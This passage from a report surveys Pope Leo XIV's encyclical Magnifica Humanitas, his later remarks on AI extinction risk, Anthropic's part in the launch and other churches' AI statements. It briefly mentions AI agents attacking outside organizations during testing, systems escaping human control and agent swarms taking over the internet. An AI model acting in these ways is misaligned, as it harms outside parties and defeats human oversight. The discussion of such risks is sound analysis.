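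Improving human beings does not necessarily lead to contempt for people who need help. Doctors correct short sight and vaccinate children, and few people conclude that the short-sighted or the sick are worth less. Leo accepts that relieving suffering is right (118). He distinguishes technology that serves human relationships from an outlook that despises human limits, but he gives no test for telling them apart. A hearing aid is clearly acceptable to him, but an implant that lets its owner remember every conversation might help a doctor care for patients or help an employer rank staff.

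*Magnifica Humanitas* makes a stronger argument in paragraph 161, which points out that some regions spend money on dreams of enhancement while others lack basic equipment that could save millions of lives. Even a transhumanist could agree with this argument and find it embarrassing.

Leo sees some good in human limits. He writes that people learn compassion and generosity through illness, failure and loss (119), and that eliminating suffering entirely would in the end extinguish love (120). This is plausible for grief, since nobody can love a person and be indifferent to their death, but much less plausible for malaria. He adds that, for Christians, becoming "more than human" is possible through God's grace and not through technology (127 and 128).

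In the encyclical's most sweeping sentence about the future, Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (126). In context, he means that people must not give up their capacity for relationship and love in order to become something supposedly better. He cannot mean that no machine may outperform us at any task, since he has already said that machines do. But if it is wrong to replace humanity, it is presumably also wrong to build a machine that might do so by killing everyone. Leo does not draw this conclusion himself, but a Catholic opponent of superintelligence could quote paragraph 126 with some justification.

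### Rules for AI in war

Leo calls just war theory "outdated" because governments have used it to justify any kind of war, though he keeps the right to self-defence in the strictest sense (192). He argues that AI makes it easier for leaders to resort to war by making fighting quicker and more impersonal. Like Francis, he denies that moral judgement is a calculation. His central rule is that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems" (198).

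In paragraph 199 he gives three criteria for judging military AI. The examples in the table do not come from the encyclical.

| Criterion | What Leo requires | A case that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | Those who design, train, authorize and use a system must be identifiable and accountable | A drone hits a school, and the army and the software company blame each other |
| Time for moral judgement | Speed must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision | An officer gets eight seconds to approve each strike so that the army can fire before the enemy does |
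| Protection of civilians | Those who select targets must not confuse civilians with fighters or ignore the harm to them | A program marks every man of military age in a district as a fighter |

Paragraph 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas* sets out some "non-negotiable requirements". Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision. Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Countries also need a shared framework to curb the arms race.

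The criterion about time is the most useful because it rules out human control that consists only of pressing a button when asked. It is also the hardest to keep, since an army that gives its officers five minutes to think may lose to one that gives them none. Few armies will therefore follow it unless others do. Leo recognizes this in demanding an international framework, but governments had still not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty when they met in November.

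The words "or otherwise irreversible" deserve more attention than they have had. Leo is writing about weapons, but many irreversible decisions do not involve killing anyone. A company that let an AI system design and release its own successors until people could no longer take back control would be handing over an irreversible decision. Leo doesn't discuss such a case, but his rule would cover it if he extended it beyond war.

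He also wants developers to instil values and sound judgement in AI, "as far as possible", so that models can set appropriate boundaries (198). Refusing to draw up a list of civilian targets would presumably be an example. This is compatible with his rejection of "artificial moral agents" in the same paragraph. A guard dog, for comparison, can learn not to bite children without becoming a moral agent, and its owner is still responsible if it bites one.

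### The launch with Anthropic

Leo presented the encyclical himself at the Vatican on 25 May. He said that scientists, politicians, parents and teachers had influenced it. He also said he had heard "very troubling" reports of autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", a remark closer to a warning about loss of control than most of the encyclical is. He recalled the 2017 floods in Peru, when he was a missionary there, and said they had taught him about rebuilding trust as well as houses.

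Olah, whom Fortune (2026) described as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire, was an unusual guest. He began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, faces pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", including the need to make money, the wish to stay at the forefront of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reported that no leader of a major AI firm had made this argument on such a large stage before.

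Olah asked the Church for help with three questions. The first was how to support people in poor countries if AI displaces human labour on a very large scale, since the profits would go to a few rich nations and nobody has a mechanism for sharing them. The other two were what would help people flourish in a world full of AI, and what the models really are. Although Olah is a well-known safety researcher, he did not mention extinction or loss of control either.

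Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah’s remarks at Pope Leo’s event for encyclical* (2026) said it was unclear why Anthropic was the only company invited to speak. Anthropic says Olah spoke as part of its effort to widen the conversation about AI. But the company also had something to gain. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, and the pope was publicly saying that humans must control lethal decisions. Appearing with the pope also makes a company look more responsible than its competitors.

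Some critics think warnings about AI help to sell it. UnHerd (2026) used the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for dire predictions that work as publicity, because a technology that might take over the world sounds impressive. A sceptic might also see publicity in Olah's description of AI models as "subtle, odd, and beautiful". Still, he asked for critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing" and attended the launch of a text that attacks the concentration of power in companies like his, which suggests that he wanted more than good publicity.

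### Did Claude write part of it?

Within days, some readers suspected that drafters had used AI. Linch Zhang's *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* argued that the AI was most likely Anthropic's Claude. Belshaw, quoting a report in The Verge, summarizes some of the evidence: Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, rated certain paragraphs between 40% and 100% AI-written, and the word "genuinely", which Claude uses often, is more common than in earlier encyclicals.

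Zhang considered whether the Vatican had used AI only to translate. He checked AI translations of past encyclicals, and Pangram rated them 0% AI. The new encyclical's scores also vary a lot between sections, so he concluded that some drafters used AI and that Leo himself probably didn't.

Haggstrom called the evidence overwhelming. I am a little more cautious, because AI-text detectors make mistakes and formal church prose may confuse them. Still, the differences between sections are hard to explain if people wrote the whole encyclical in the same way. The Vatican does not appear to have replied publicly.

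Popes have long used drafters, and Leo is responsible for what he signed, whether a person or an AI wrote the first version. The claim of AI drafting is embarrassing mainly because he tells teachers to show people when not to use AI (140). Haggstrom had a more serious worry, that it is unwise to let an AI system influence a document about how humanity should deal with AI if the system's values might conflict with ours.

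### The silence on extinction

Leo XIV never uses the terms "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential risk". The word "survival" occurs twice, once about the income a family needs (154) and once about the infrastructure civilians depend on in war (200). The weapons he describes as "capable of destroying all of humanity" (194) are nuclear. He does not discuss the danger of someone using AI to make a biological weapon.

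A few passages come near the subject, but the danger in each comes from people with the wrong priorities, not from a system that disobeys them. Leo quotes Paul VI's warning that scientific progress without moral progress will "in the long run go against man" (94). He wants human intelligence to always guide innovation (97), and he fears that technology might dominate humanity (110).

The drafters must have known of the warning about humanity's survival in *Antiqua et Nova*. Leo refers readers to that note for a fuller treatment of AI, and his section on weapons cites its paragraphs 99 and 103. The warning is in paragraph 101. This suggests that someone chose to leave it out, or at least did not think it important enough to repeat.

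Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, compared the encyclical's passages on biased algorithms and water use to an AI ethics paper from 2022. He accepted that these are real problems but thought Leo had failed to take transformative AI seriously. For example, he argued, Leo recommends retraining workers, which may help if a factory closes but not if machines can do almost every job.

That is slightly unfair, because Leo also calls for redistribution and "new rights of access to essential goods" (153), and asks how people can take part in society where work disappears (154). But Hashim is right that Leo gives few specifics. One reader of the article asked whether the head of an AI company would prefer an encyclical with a lecture about water or one with a rule that no powerful model may be released without independent testing. Leo asks for independent oversight (106), but not for tests before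 release.

Haggstrom considered the omission worse than anything Leo says about jobs, and "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging text. He blamed the omission on Leo's view of machine intelligence and feared that readers would conclude the risk is too remote to take seriously. Mowshowitz agreed that paragraph 99 lets Leo avoid the subject. Ball wanted the Church to consider what humans should do when they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet, a question one can ask without believing that machines have souls or feelings.

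Other readers thought the critics had expected the wrong document. Carlo Martinucci, a Catholic who puts the chance of disaster from AI at 10%, told Mowshowitz's readers that the encyclical is really about Catholic social doctrine in a time shaped by AI. He also thought paragraph 98 deserved more credit. Levin, in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, praised the document as an invitation to a worldwide discussion. UnHerd praised Leo for not letting the people who sell AI define the debate. US Senator Chris Murphy called the encyclical's stance against monopolies "really important".

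There is a good case for making concentrated power the main target, because it already exists and nobody has to accept a forecast about superintelligence before acting on it. The competition that makes a few companies powerful also gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Independent inspectors with real authority could look for both biased hiring software and signs that a model is escaping control. A reader of Transformer added that nobody knows whether AI will keep improving so fast, and that warnings that sound exaggerated could backfire.

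But the case does not justify complete silence. Leo could have kept his emphasis and still given the risk one of the encyclical's 245 paragraphs. The Vatican departments had included a paragraph on it a year earlier. Uncertainty about the future is a reason to describe the danger as uncertain rather than omit it. Fairer ownership would not remove the danger either, since a cooperative owned equally by everyone on Earth could still build a machine it could not control. Leo spoke about catastrophic risk later in 2026, so the omission probably does not mean that he thinks the risk is absurd.

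### The complaint that Leo is too fearful

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the opposite criticism. ITIF's *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* argues that Leo concentrates on dangers and says too little about how AI can improve lives, for instance by helping doctors diagnose patients in places with few specialists. It compares this to a food policy that focuses on preventing contamination and neglects feeding the hungry. In its view, the best response to worries about AI is to spread useful applications faster.

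Leo acknowledges that technology can "heal, connect, educate and protect" (9), but ITIF is right that he rarely goes into detail. A sick child in a village without a doctor is worse off when a good diagnostic program arrives two years late. Given his concern for the poor, Leo could have weighed that harm when he defended a slower pace.

ITIF is less convincing when it compares AI to a hammer, which can build a house or serve as a weapon. Unlike a hammer, an AI system can rank job applicants, and someone has to decide what it measures, ignores and rewards before it is used. Leo's claim that AI is never morally neutral rests on these criteria (104). ITIF also regards AI as no more exceptional than the printing press or the internet. But Leo's remark about systems that grow instead of being built is a reason to treat AI differently, because finding out how such systems work takes research that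 the printing press did not require.

The complaints from both sides are easier to reconcile than they look. Mowshowitz thinks Leo's plans for protecting jobs would do great economic damage and that Leo ignores the greatest danger. Someone could consistently want hospitals to adopt today's diagnostic software much faster and nobody to build a superintelligence.

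## Pope Leo XIV's speeches and interviews on AI

Leo XIV has also talked about AI to students, lawmakers, diplomats and scientists. Until September 2026 he mostly warned them about the dangers he describes in *Magnifica Humanitas*, such as automated war, unjust algorithms and the power of a few companies. That month, on the papal plane, he addressed a journalist's question about whether AI could wipe out humanity, a danger he had left out of the encyclical.

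### From the papal name to a "spiral of annihilation"

Leo named AI as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election in May 2025, according to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. His papal name honours Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum*. In an interview that year, he said that the Church is "not against the advances of technology, not at all", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI*. He feared that science without a relationship to faith would become "an empty, cold shell" and do great damage to "what humanity is about". This fear concerns what people will be like and does not imply that he expected anyone to die.

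Leo XIV (2025) sounded warmer in a November message to the Builders AI Forum. He wrote that love, freedom and closeness to God give intelligence its deepest meaning, "whether artificial or human", and hoped for AI that is "intelligent, relational and guided by love". Six months later he wrote in the encyclical that machines do not know from within what love means. The two statements are consistent if he meant that love should guide the people who build AI, though that isn't the most natural reading of the message.

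On 14 May 2026, the day before he signed the encyclical, Leo spoke at La Sapienza University in Rome. Winfield and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’*, report that he used the phrase about Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran. He was describing what armies were already doing to people with new technology, not human extinction. He complained that governments were spending more on weapons at the expense of schools and healthcare. He also wanted closer monitoring of military and civilian AI, so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices".

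### July to September 2026

In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) greeted the AI for Good summit, a UN event in Geneva, on 8 July. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed the text for him. Parolin wrote that the encyclical drew partly on troubling accounts of "potential misuses of algorithms" and "the loss of human agency in critical areas". A footnote refers to Leo's speech at the encyclical's launch in May, where he talked about autonomous weapons practically beyond human reach. If Parolin had that passage in mind, his version is much vaguer, since "loss of human agency" could mean anything from a runaway weapon to a clerk who always follows the computer's advice.

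On 21 August, in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) told lawmakers that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, keep personal data private and strengthen democratic institutions, with oversight at local, national and international levels. He also warned that poor countries could become dependent on rich ones for technology. He quoted paragraphs 106 and 107 of the encyclical but left out what both say about slowing down, although few of his audiences were in a better position to act on it.

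Later that month he addressed the International Institute of Administrative Sciences. Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI* reports that he warned against entrusting decisions about life to machines. *Pope Leo XIV warns against entrusting human-life decisions to machines* (Berdejo, 2026) reports that he also called for an ethical framework for AI. Public officials could apply his warning outside war, for instance to software that ranks patients for a liver transplant.

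In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, delivered on 24 September, Leo XIV (2026) began with the good that AI might do in medicine, food and energy. He then said that autonomous weapons and "sophisticated cyber capabilities" could endanger international peace if people developed or used them without adequate safeguards. He said of the climate, "We cannot respond to these challenges only after disaster has already struck", which is the most useful sentence in the speech for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. Pope Francis and *Antiqua et Nova* had recommended nearly the opposite for AI, which was to respond as its effects became clearer. Leo did not apply the sentence to AI, but he came close when he asked scientists to consider the consequences of their choices for humanity "from the outset".

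That day's coverage included The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026), although it quotes nothing from Leo about an apocalypse. The article also quotes Paolo Benanti on the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed. "This is not happening on day zero for the Holy See," said Benanti, who had just attended an AI summit hosted by King Charles. He thought AI could change society on a scale "very hard to predict".

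In Paris the next day, Leo met President Emmanuel Macron, spoke at the Élysée Palace and then visited UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The Watcher Post's *Cosa ha detto il Papa in Francia riguardo l’IA* (2026) lists AI, peace, education and human dignity as his themes. According to CNA's *Pope Leo warns that AI is creating 'paradise of machines'* (2026), he saw "an urgent need for education in ethical discernment". Education may well help a teenager who confides in a chatbot, but it works slowly, since a child who started school that month will not be able to vote until about 2038.

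### The press conference of 28 September

Leo took questions for 23 minutes in front of more than 80 journalists on his flight back to Rome from Metz on 28 September, according to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026). One asked whether he worried that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity or even wipe it out, and what the United States and China should do.

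That month, an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, as Winfield reported. President Trump had called such fears a hoax and repeated this to the UN General Assembly a week before Leo's flight, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026).

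Leo made several points in his answer:

- He was not in "panic mode", and he sleeps at night.
- The concerns of many AI experts "should be taken seriously". He did not think they were "fake news" that people spread for financial or other benefit.
- Political leaders, AI companies and social organizations should meet to look at what is already happening and "what could be down the road".
- The Vatican, which now has its own AI commission, would keep looking for ways to stop AI from reaching a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation".

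Newspapers stressed different parts of the pope's remarks. The Tablet led with the point that he was not losing sleep over an AI apocalypse, and The Straits Times led with his view that the danger was real enough to discuss. Both accounts are accurate, since a person can want a danger monitored without losing sleep over it.

Leo did not mention in the encyclical that AI could destroy humanity, but on the plane he treated this as something the Vatican should help to prevent. He also raised a separate danger, that AI could remove people "from the conversation", leaving them alive but without a say. This is the end point of slow displacement, which he had often written about.

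Leo did not explain how AI might destroy humanity. Winfield described the concerns as being about AI "going rogue", but those are her words. Leo could have meant a system that escapes control, a war between automated armies, or both.

### Leo and Trump

Leo did not name Trump. The Straits Times called the answer "an apparent rebuke", which seems right, because "fake news" is Trump's favourite insult and he had been calling the danger a hoax all month. But Leo's denial also applies to people unconnected to Trump, such as critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Leo did not explain how he knew that the experts weren't doing this, but he didn't really need to, because a warning can be true even if it is profitable.

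Trump and Leo disagree about whether the problem exists and who should deal with it. Trump considered himself a sufficient guardrail and often warned that the United States must stay ahead of China. Leo wanted many kinds of people to discuss the problem, and said that to "close our eyes" was probably not the most responsible way to proceed. This is a sensible reply to the theory that the problem is a hoax, but it does little to address the rivalry between the two countries. If Washington and Beijing each fear that the other will build a dangerous system first, they need some way of checking on each other, and Leo did not suggest one.

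Trump had already arranged a meeting with technology executives for the following day. The Straits Times expected Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia to attend. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the aim was to balance innovation and oversight. Leo had asked for a wider group that included social organizations.

Leo criticized Huang most sharply, referring to him only as the head of Nvidia. He had read that day that Huang claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI, and remarked that the same man wanted "no limits placed and no government regulation". Earlier that month, Huang had told CBS News that he agreed with Trump that safety concerns were overblown. Huang's position is consistent, because a company can want guardrails against ordinary faults without believing in an apocalypse. But a company that chooses its own guardrails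 can also remove them when they become expensive, which is a good reason to want regulation as well.

### Five considerations for AI scientists

Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October that he thought they shared a certain unease about how AI was developing, and that people knew which direction to take but were not doing enough. He then offered five considerations. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) led with the last, his request for international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice. Leo wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about developing AI as well as using it, and to get a remedy for any harm.

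He began by denying that the future of AI is predetermined. He said people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them "and, when necessary, reject" them, in the English version that Silverman quotes. He criticized those who see AI only as a race for looking at the finishing line and forgetting the people left behind. If the worst warnings about AI are right, the race could also kill the people who win it.

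His second consideration was that machines are tools rather than persons, so he argued against giving them rights or legal personality. Companies already have legal personality, which lets them own property, sign contracts and be sued. Leo feared that extending it to AI would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people dealing with a faceless entity.

If an AI agent ran a delivery firm in its own name, one of its vans crippled a cyclist, and the agent were the only defendant and had just €2,000, the cyclist would get only that amount. The company that built the agent and took its profits would pay nothing. A parliament could prevent this by requiring the agent to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Leo's argument is therefore strongest against using legal personality to shield companies from liability. He could reply that the cyclist is also owed an explanation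 from a human being, which insurance would not provide.

A parliament could in principle give AI systems protective rights without excusing their makers, just as many countries protect dogs from cruelty without making dogs liable for anything. Leo's objection to rights depends mainly on his view, quoted from the encyclical, that machines feel neither joy nor pain. Chris Olah of Anthropic had gently questioned that view at the encyclical's launch. Leo did not mention another reason to refuse legal personality, which is that a system able to own money and hire people would be harder to stop if it escaped its makers' control.

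Leo then said that some decisions must never be delegated, and gave two examples from outside war, putting someone on a list of suspects and recording them in a border-control database. Silverman quotes him as saying that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". Oversight is a weaker requirement than a ban on delegation. If software adds names to a watch list and an official reviews them each week, a human oversees the decisions, but the agency has still delegated them to the software.

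For the same reason, Leo again said that AI must be "disarmed", and he encouraged the governments about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. They ended the meeting without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

### What Leo has said about a pause

Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium", meaning the arguments of September. Winfield wrote that Leo had called for a slowdown in the encyclical. "Slowdown" is a fair description, but "pause" overstates what he said, because people who want an AI pause usually want companies to stop training more powerful models until they have met some condition, and Leo does not appear to have asked for that.

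| Occasion in 2026 | What Leo said | What it would slow or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclical, May | He defended "a slower pace in adopting AI" and wanted politics able to slow things down | The use of AI, and perhaps its development |
| Catholic legislators, August | Lawmakers should guide innovation and not hinder it | Nothing in particular |
| Flight from France, September | AI must not reach a point where it could destroy humanity | Perhaps the development of some systems, though he didn't say which |
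| AI scientists, October | People must sometimes reject applications of AI | Particular uses |

Some dangers arise before an AI system is put to use, so rejecting particular applications comes too late to prevent them. In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organizations while researchers were testing them. Leo came closer to addressing this problem in October, when he said that a reliable system has greater value than one that is "exceptionally powerful" but whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. But a company could agree with him and sell the reliable system while still building the powerful one. Leo said only that uncontrollable systems are worth less, whereas Benanti calls building them morally unacceptable.

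A pope may reasonably leave such details to governments and engineers. Still, Leo does not avoid specific policies on principle. He supports a ban on autonomous weapons, and his diplomats have asked for an immediate moratorium on them. The institutions he asked for in October might also be able to delay a dangerous project if governments gave them the power to do more than examine it.

Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI at the end of October, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Leo has not signed the institute's statement, and on the plane he took the experts' concerns seriously without endorsing their proposals, so Tegmark's praise is not evidence that Leo supports the prohibition.

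### How much an answer on a plane counts

The Vatican files the transcript of the press conference, the Holy See's *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), among Leo's speeches. That does not make his answer formal teaching, and by the Church's usual criteria an unscripted reply carries far less authority than an encyclical. Leo also repeatedly used phrases such as "I think" and "probably" in his answer, and a month later he did not include the destruction of humanity among his five considerations.

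Popes can also say things to reporters on planes that they would not put in a formal document. Haynes recalls that Francis's seemingly off-the-cuff remarks to reporters were often among the more controversial moments of his papacy (*Leo's in-flight press conference showed us who the Pope is*, 2026). Leo's answer was cautious by comparison, and he returned to part of it in his prepared text of 30 October, where he spoke of systems that people cannot adequately control.

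Leo's answer may be better evidence of his own beliefs than the encyclical, because he had no drafters beside him and nobody could have edited his words afterwards. The answer's lower rank matters more for what happens next. A bishop who wants his diocese to support limits on AI can cite the encyclical on monopolies or weapons, but on extinction he can cite only a remark to reporters.

Leo's public position therefore shifted between May and September, but less than the headlines suggest. On the plane, he gave a warning that was in *Antiqua et Nova* but not in the encyclical, after a month in which the heads of AI companies had talked mostly about the same danger. He may have become more worried, or this may have been the first time a journalist asked him about it in public. The Vatican's written statements have since become more specific only about weapons, in a November paper by its diplomats.

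## Statements from other churches and religions

Jerry Pillay, the general secretary of the World Council of Churches (WCC), mentioned the possibility that AI could end humanity in June 2026, three months before Leo XIV did so at his press conference. According to the WCC's *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026), Pillay told an interfaith meeting that even many of AI's pioneers had warned of "potentially existential risks". But one officer's speech commits a church body to very little, and the texts that religious assemblies have voted on tend to be about work, regulation and the environment.

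### The World Council of Churches

The World Council of Churches (WCC) has more than 350 member churches, most of them Protestant, Anglican or Orthodox. The Catholic Church is not a member. The WCC cannot give its members orders, so its statements show only what their representatives agreed on. Its central committee, which usually meets every two years, is its main governing body between assemblies.

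In June 2023 a World Council of Churches committee issued a statement expressing concern about the speed of generative AI's development and the lack of effective rules for a technology with "such vast acknowledged potential for harm as well as for good" (World Council of Churches, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, 2023). The committee asked churches to press their governments for swift regulation and for ways to hold people accountable. Southern Baptists, in a resolution the same month, asked leaders only for "care and discernment".

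The committee also asked theological colleges to study what AI means for "human self-understanding". It accepted that "narrowly constrained applications" of AI were already useful. That description covers a program that looks for tumours in X-rays but not a chatbot that will discuss anything. The committee may therefore have had in mind something like the distinction campaigners against superintelligence now make between tools and more general systems.

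Since then the WCC's leaders have talked most about money and power. In August 2025 the WCC and five other international church bodies wanted to rescue technology from "the death-dealing logic of Empire", meaning economic and political domination. They asked companies to include marginalized people in the design of AI and to supply it to poor countries at reduced cost, according to the WCC's *Faith communities issue urgent call to transform AI from profit to life*.

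Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the German Lutheran bishop who chairs the World Council of Churches' central committee, offered ten theses on AI in June 2026. In the council's *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026), he complains that data corporations have become like monopolies and that rules have not kept up with technology. He had already welcomed *Magnifica Humanitas* as a strong contribution to the debate. According to the council's *What kind of world are we hoping to build* (2026), he described data corporations' power as "virtually uncontrollable", a word that people who fear superintelligence use about machines.

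The World Council of Churches (WCC) held an online panel on the risks of artificial general intelligence in February 2026, which more than 200 people attended. Scientists, ethicists and theologians discussed the race between the United States and China and whether international rules could limit it, according to the WCC's *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI—and how faith communities respond* (2026). The panel did not set policy for the WCC.

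In his June speech, Pillay argued that letting machines make decisions that could kill or injure someone undermines "the God-given dignity of every human being". Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation", because it reduces a person to data points. Pillay supported a global ban on fully autonomous weapons. For other weapons that use AI, he set three conditions: people must be able to interrupt the system at any stage, its operators must "fully comprehend" its abilities, limits and possible consequences, and human beings must answer for any harm.

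Pillay's condition about understanding is much stricter than it looks. Developers of large AI models keep finding abilities and faults they did not expect, so a lieutenant with two weeks' training can hardly know them all. Taken literally, the condition would prevent an army from putting such a model in a weapon.

The WCC went further still on 15 June, when it joined more than 100 organizations in asking companies and states to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* explains that this includes systems that only advise. If a program suggested ten buildings to bomb, and an officer who knew its weaknesses spent an hour checking each one, Pillay's conditions might allow this use of AI, but the joint statement would not.

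Pillay mentioned existential risk as a reason for uniform global regulation, then discussed surveillance, weapons, lost jobs and the wealth of "ultra-elites". He did not suggest a rule to stop an AI system from escaping control. He said that machines can never acquire moral reasoning or empathy, a stronger claim than the one in *Antiqua et Nova*, which says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

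### The Church of England on work

The General Synod, the Church of England's national assembly of bishops, clergy and lay people, can make church law, but a motion like the one it passed on AI in February 2024 only expresses its opinion. Members approved it overwhelmingly on a show of hands. The Church of England (2024) published the text, in which the Synod:

- affirmed the dignity and value of purposeful work, "whether paid or unpaid"
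- endorsed the Rome Call
- backed five principles for judging whether platforms such as delivery apps treat workers fairly
- encouraged parishes and other church bodies to pay at least the living wage
- asked for advice on fair work, including its effects on women and ideas such as a basic income

Archbishop Justin Welby proposed the amendment on the Rome Call. When he signed the Call two months later, his church's assembly had already voted in support.

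Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, gave the theological reason for the motion, saying that God placed human beings in a garden and gave them a task, so work is more than a way to earn a wage. He also told members about people in developing countries who label data for chatbots, often for low wages, and whose work users never see.

Croft called work "related intimately to human dignity", but if dignity depended on work, people would lose some of their worth when a machine took their job, and those too ill to work would have little to begin with. The motion avoids this problem by calling work a "component of human flourishing", since someone can flourish less without being worth less. The motion also includes unpaid work, so a retired bus driver who runs a food bank has what the Synod wants to protect. If machines did nearly every paid job, the Synod's approach would raise questions about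 how to share the income and keep people usefully occupied.

The motion's most practical part is the request about wages, because a parish can easily tell whether it pays its cleaner enough. It is harder for a company to tell whether it complies with most of the Rome Call. The motion makes no specific requests of governments or AI companies and does not mention catastrophe. In the debate, Welby compared science and technology to "a lion that can and must be tamed". Many bishops see technology this way, but people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could control it.

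### The Latter-day Saints' rules for themselves

Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Utah-based Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, introduced the church's guiding principles on AI to its employees on 13 March 2024. Members regard the church's president and apostles as prophets. The church says the principles support responsible use of AI by its own workforce, though they may also help members (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2024).

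The church promises to use AI "to support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children. It will tell people when they are dealing with AI, protect sacred and personal information, and regularly test what its systems produce. These promises overlap with the Rome Call, but here the church both makes the rules and employs the people who must follow them. The principles include no requests to governments.

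In December 2025 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints added guidance for members on AI to its General Handbook. According to *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), someone preparing a talk may use AI for research or editing but must still do the spiritual work. Leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial or legal matters. If a man with heavy debts asks his bishop for help, for example, the bishop should refer him to a competent professional.

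Latter-day Saints value human beings because they believe that humans are eternal intelligences whom God organized as his literal spirit children before the world existed, as Deseret News' *Church of Jesus Christ won't use AI to create images of Jesus* (2025) explains. Most other churches teach that God created people from nothing. Latter-day Saint scripture defines intelligence as "light and truth", and Gong concludes that in this sense neither divine nor human intelligence can be artificial.

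The Vatican uses several pages of philosophical argument to distinguish human intelligence from machine intelligence. Latter-day Saints base the distinction on people's origin as children of God, so a machine that surpassed everyone at everything would still not be one. Like the Vatican's argument, this defends human worth but gives no reason to think people would be safe from such a machine.

Gong wanted the church to be "neither giddy nor alarmist". He discussed deepfakes more than any other danger, because someone could use the many hours of video of church leaders to fake a message from them. In October 2025, at a summit in Vatican City, he reaffirmed the need to evaluate whether AI models portray religions accurately and respectfully. Testing this is reasonable because many people now ask chatbots about faith, and believers could mark the answers themselves.

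The apostle Quentin Cook came closer to the subject of survival in March 2026. He told students that they must use technology "as a servant, not a master", and that "the future of the Church and our very civilization" depended on people with deep faith and moral courage (Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2026). He was talking about the character of users, but faith and courage would not protect a student if a company elsewhere lost control of its AI system.

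### Orthodox patriarchs and synods

Orthodox churches govern themselves. Bartholomew, the Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople, ranks first in honour but cannot command the other churches. The Russian church broke off communion with him in 2018. An Associated Press story in Newsday calls him the spiritual leader of the world's Orthodox Christians, which makes his authority sound more like a pope's than it is.

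The patriarchate published its main social document, *For the Life of the World* (Orthodoxia News Agency, 2020), before ChatGPT was released. The document opens with the creation of human beings in the image and likeness of God, which means they are made for "free and conscious communion and union with God". This definition concerns people's purpose much more than their abilities, so passing a medical exam does not bring a program closer to meeting it.

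*Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources* welcomes the document's explicit mention of AI. But the survey finds that anyone who wants an Orthodox position on AI has to extrapolate from official views of science and technology, including those of a council that met in 2016.

In December 2024 Bartholomew opened a conference in Athens on AI and young people. The Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate (2026), an order of laymen who support him, call him a "global pioneer" on the subject. In May 2025 he warned an audience at Athens University of an "impending robotocracy" and said that faith should be humanity's safeguard.

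His other remarks suggest that "robotocracy" refers to slow displacement rather than loss of control, though the word literally means rule by robots. In the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate's *Technology and AI*, he calls AI promising and says it must not contribute to "the marginalization of the human person". He also trusts the relevant institutions to cooperate on an ethical and legal framework, so he does not seem to expect robots to take control.

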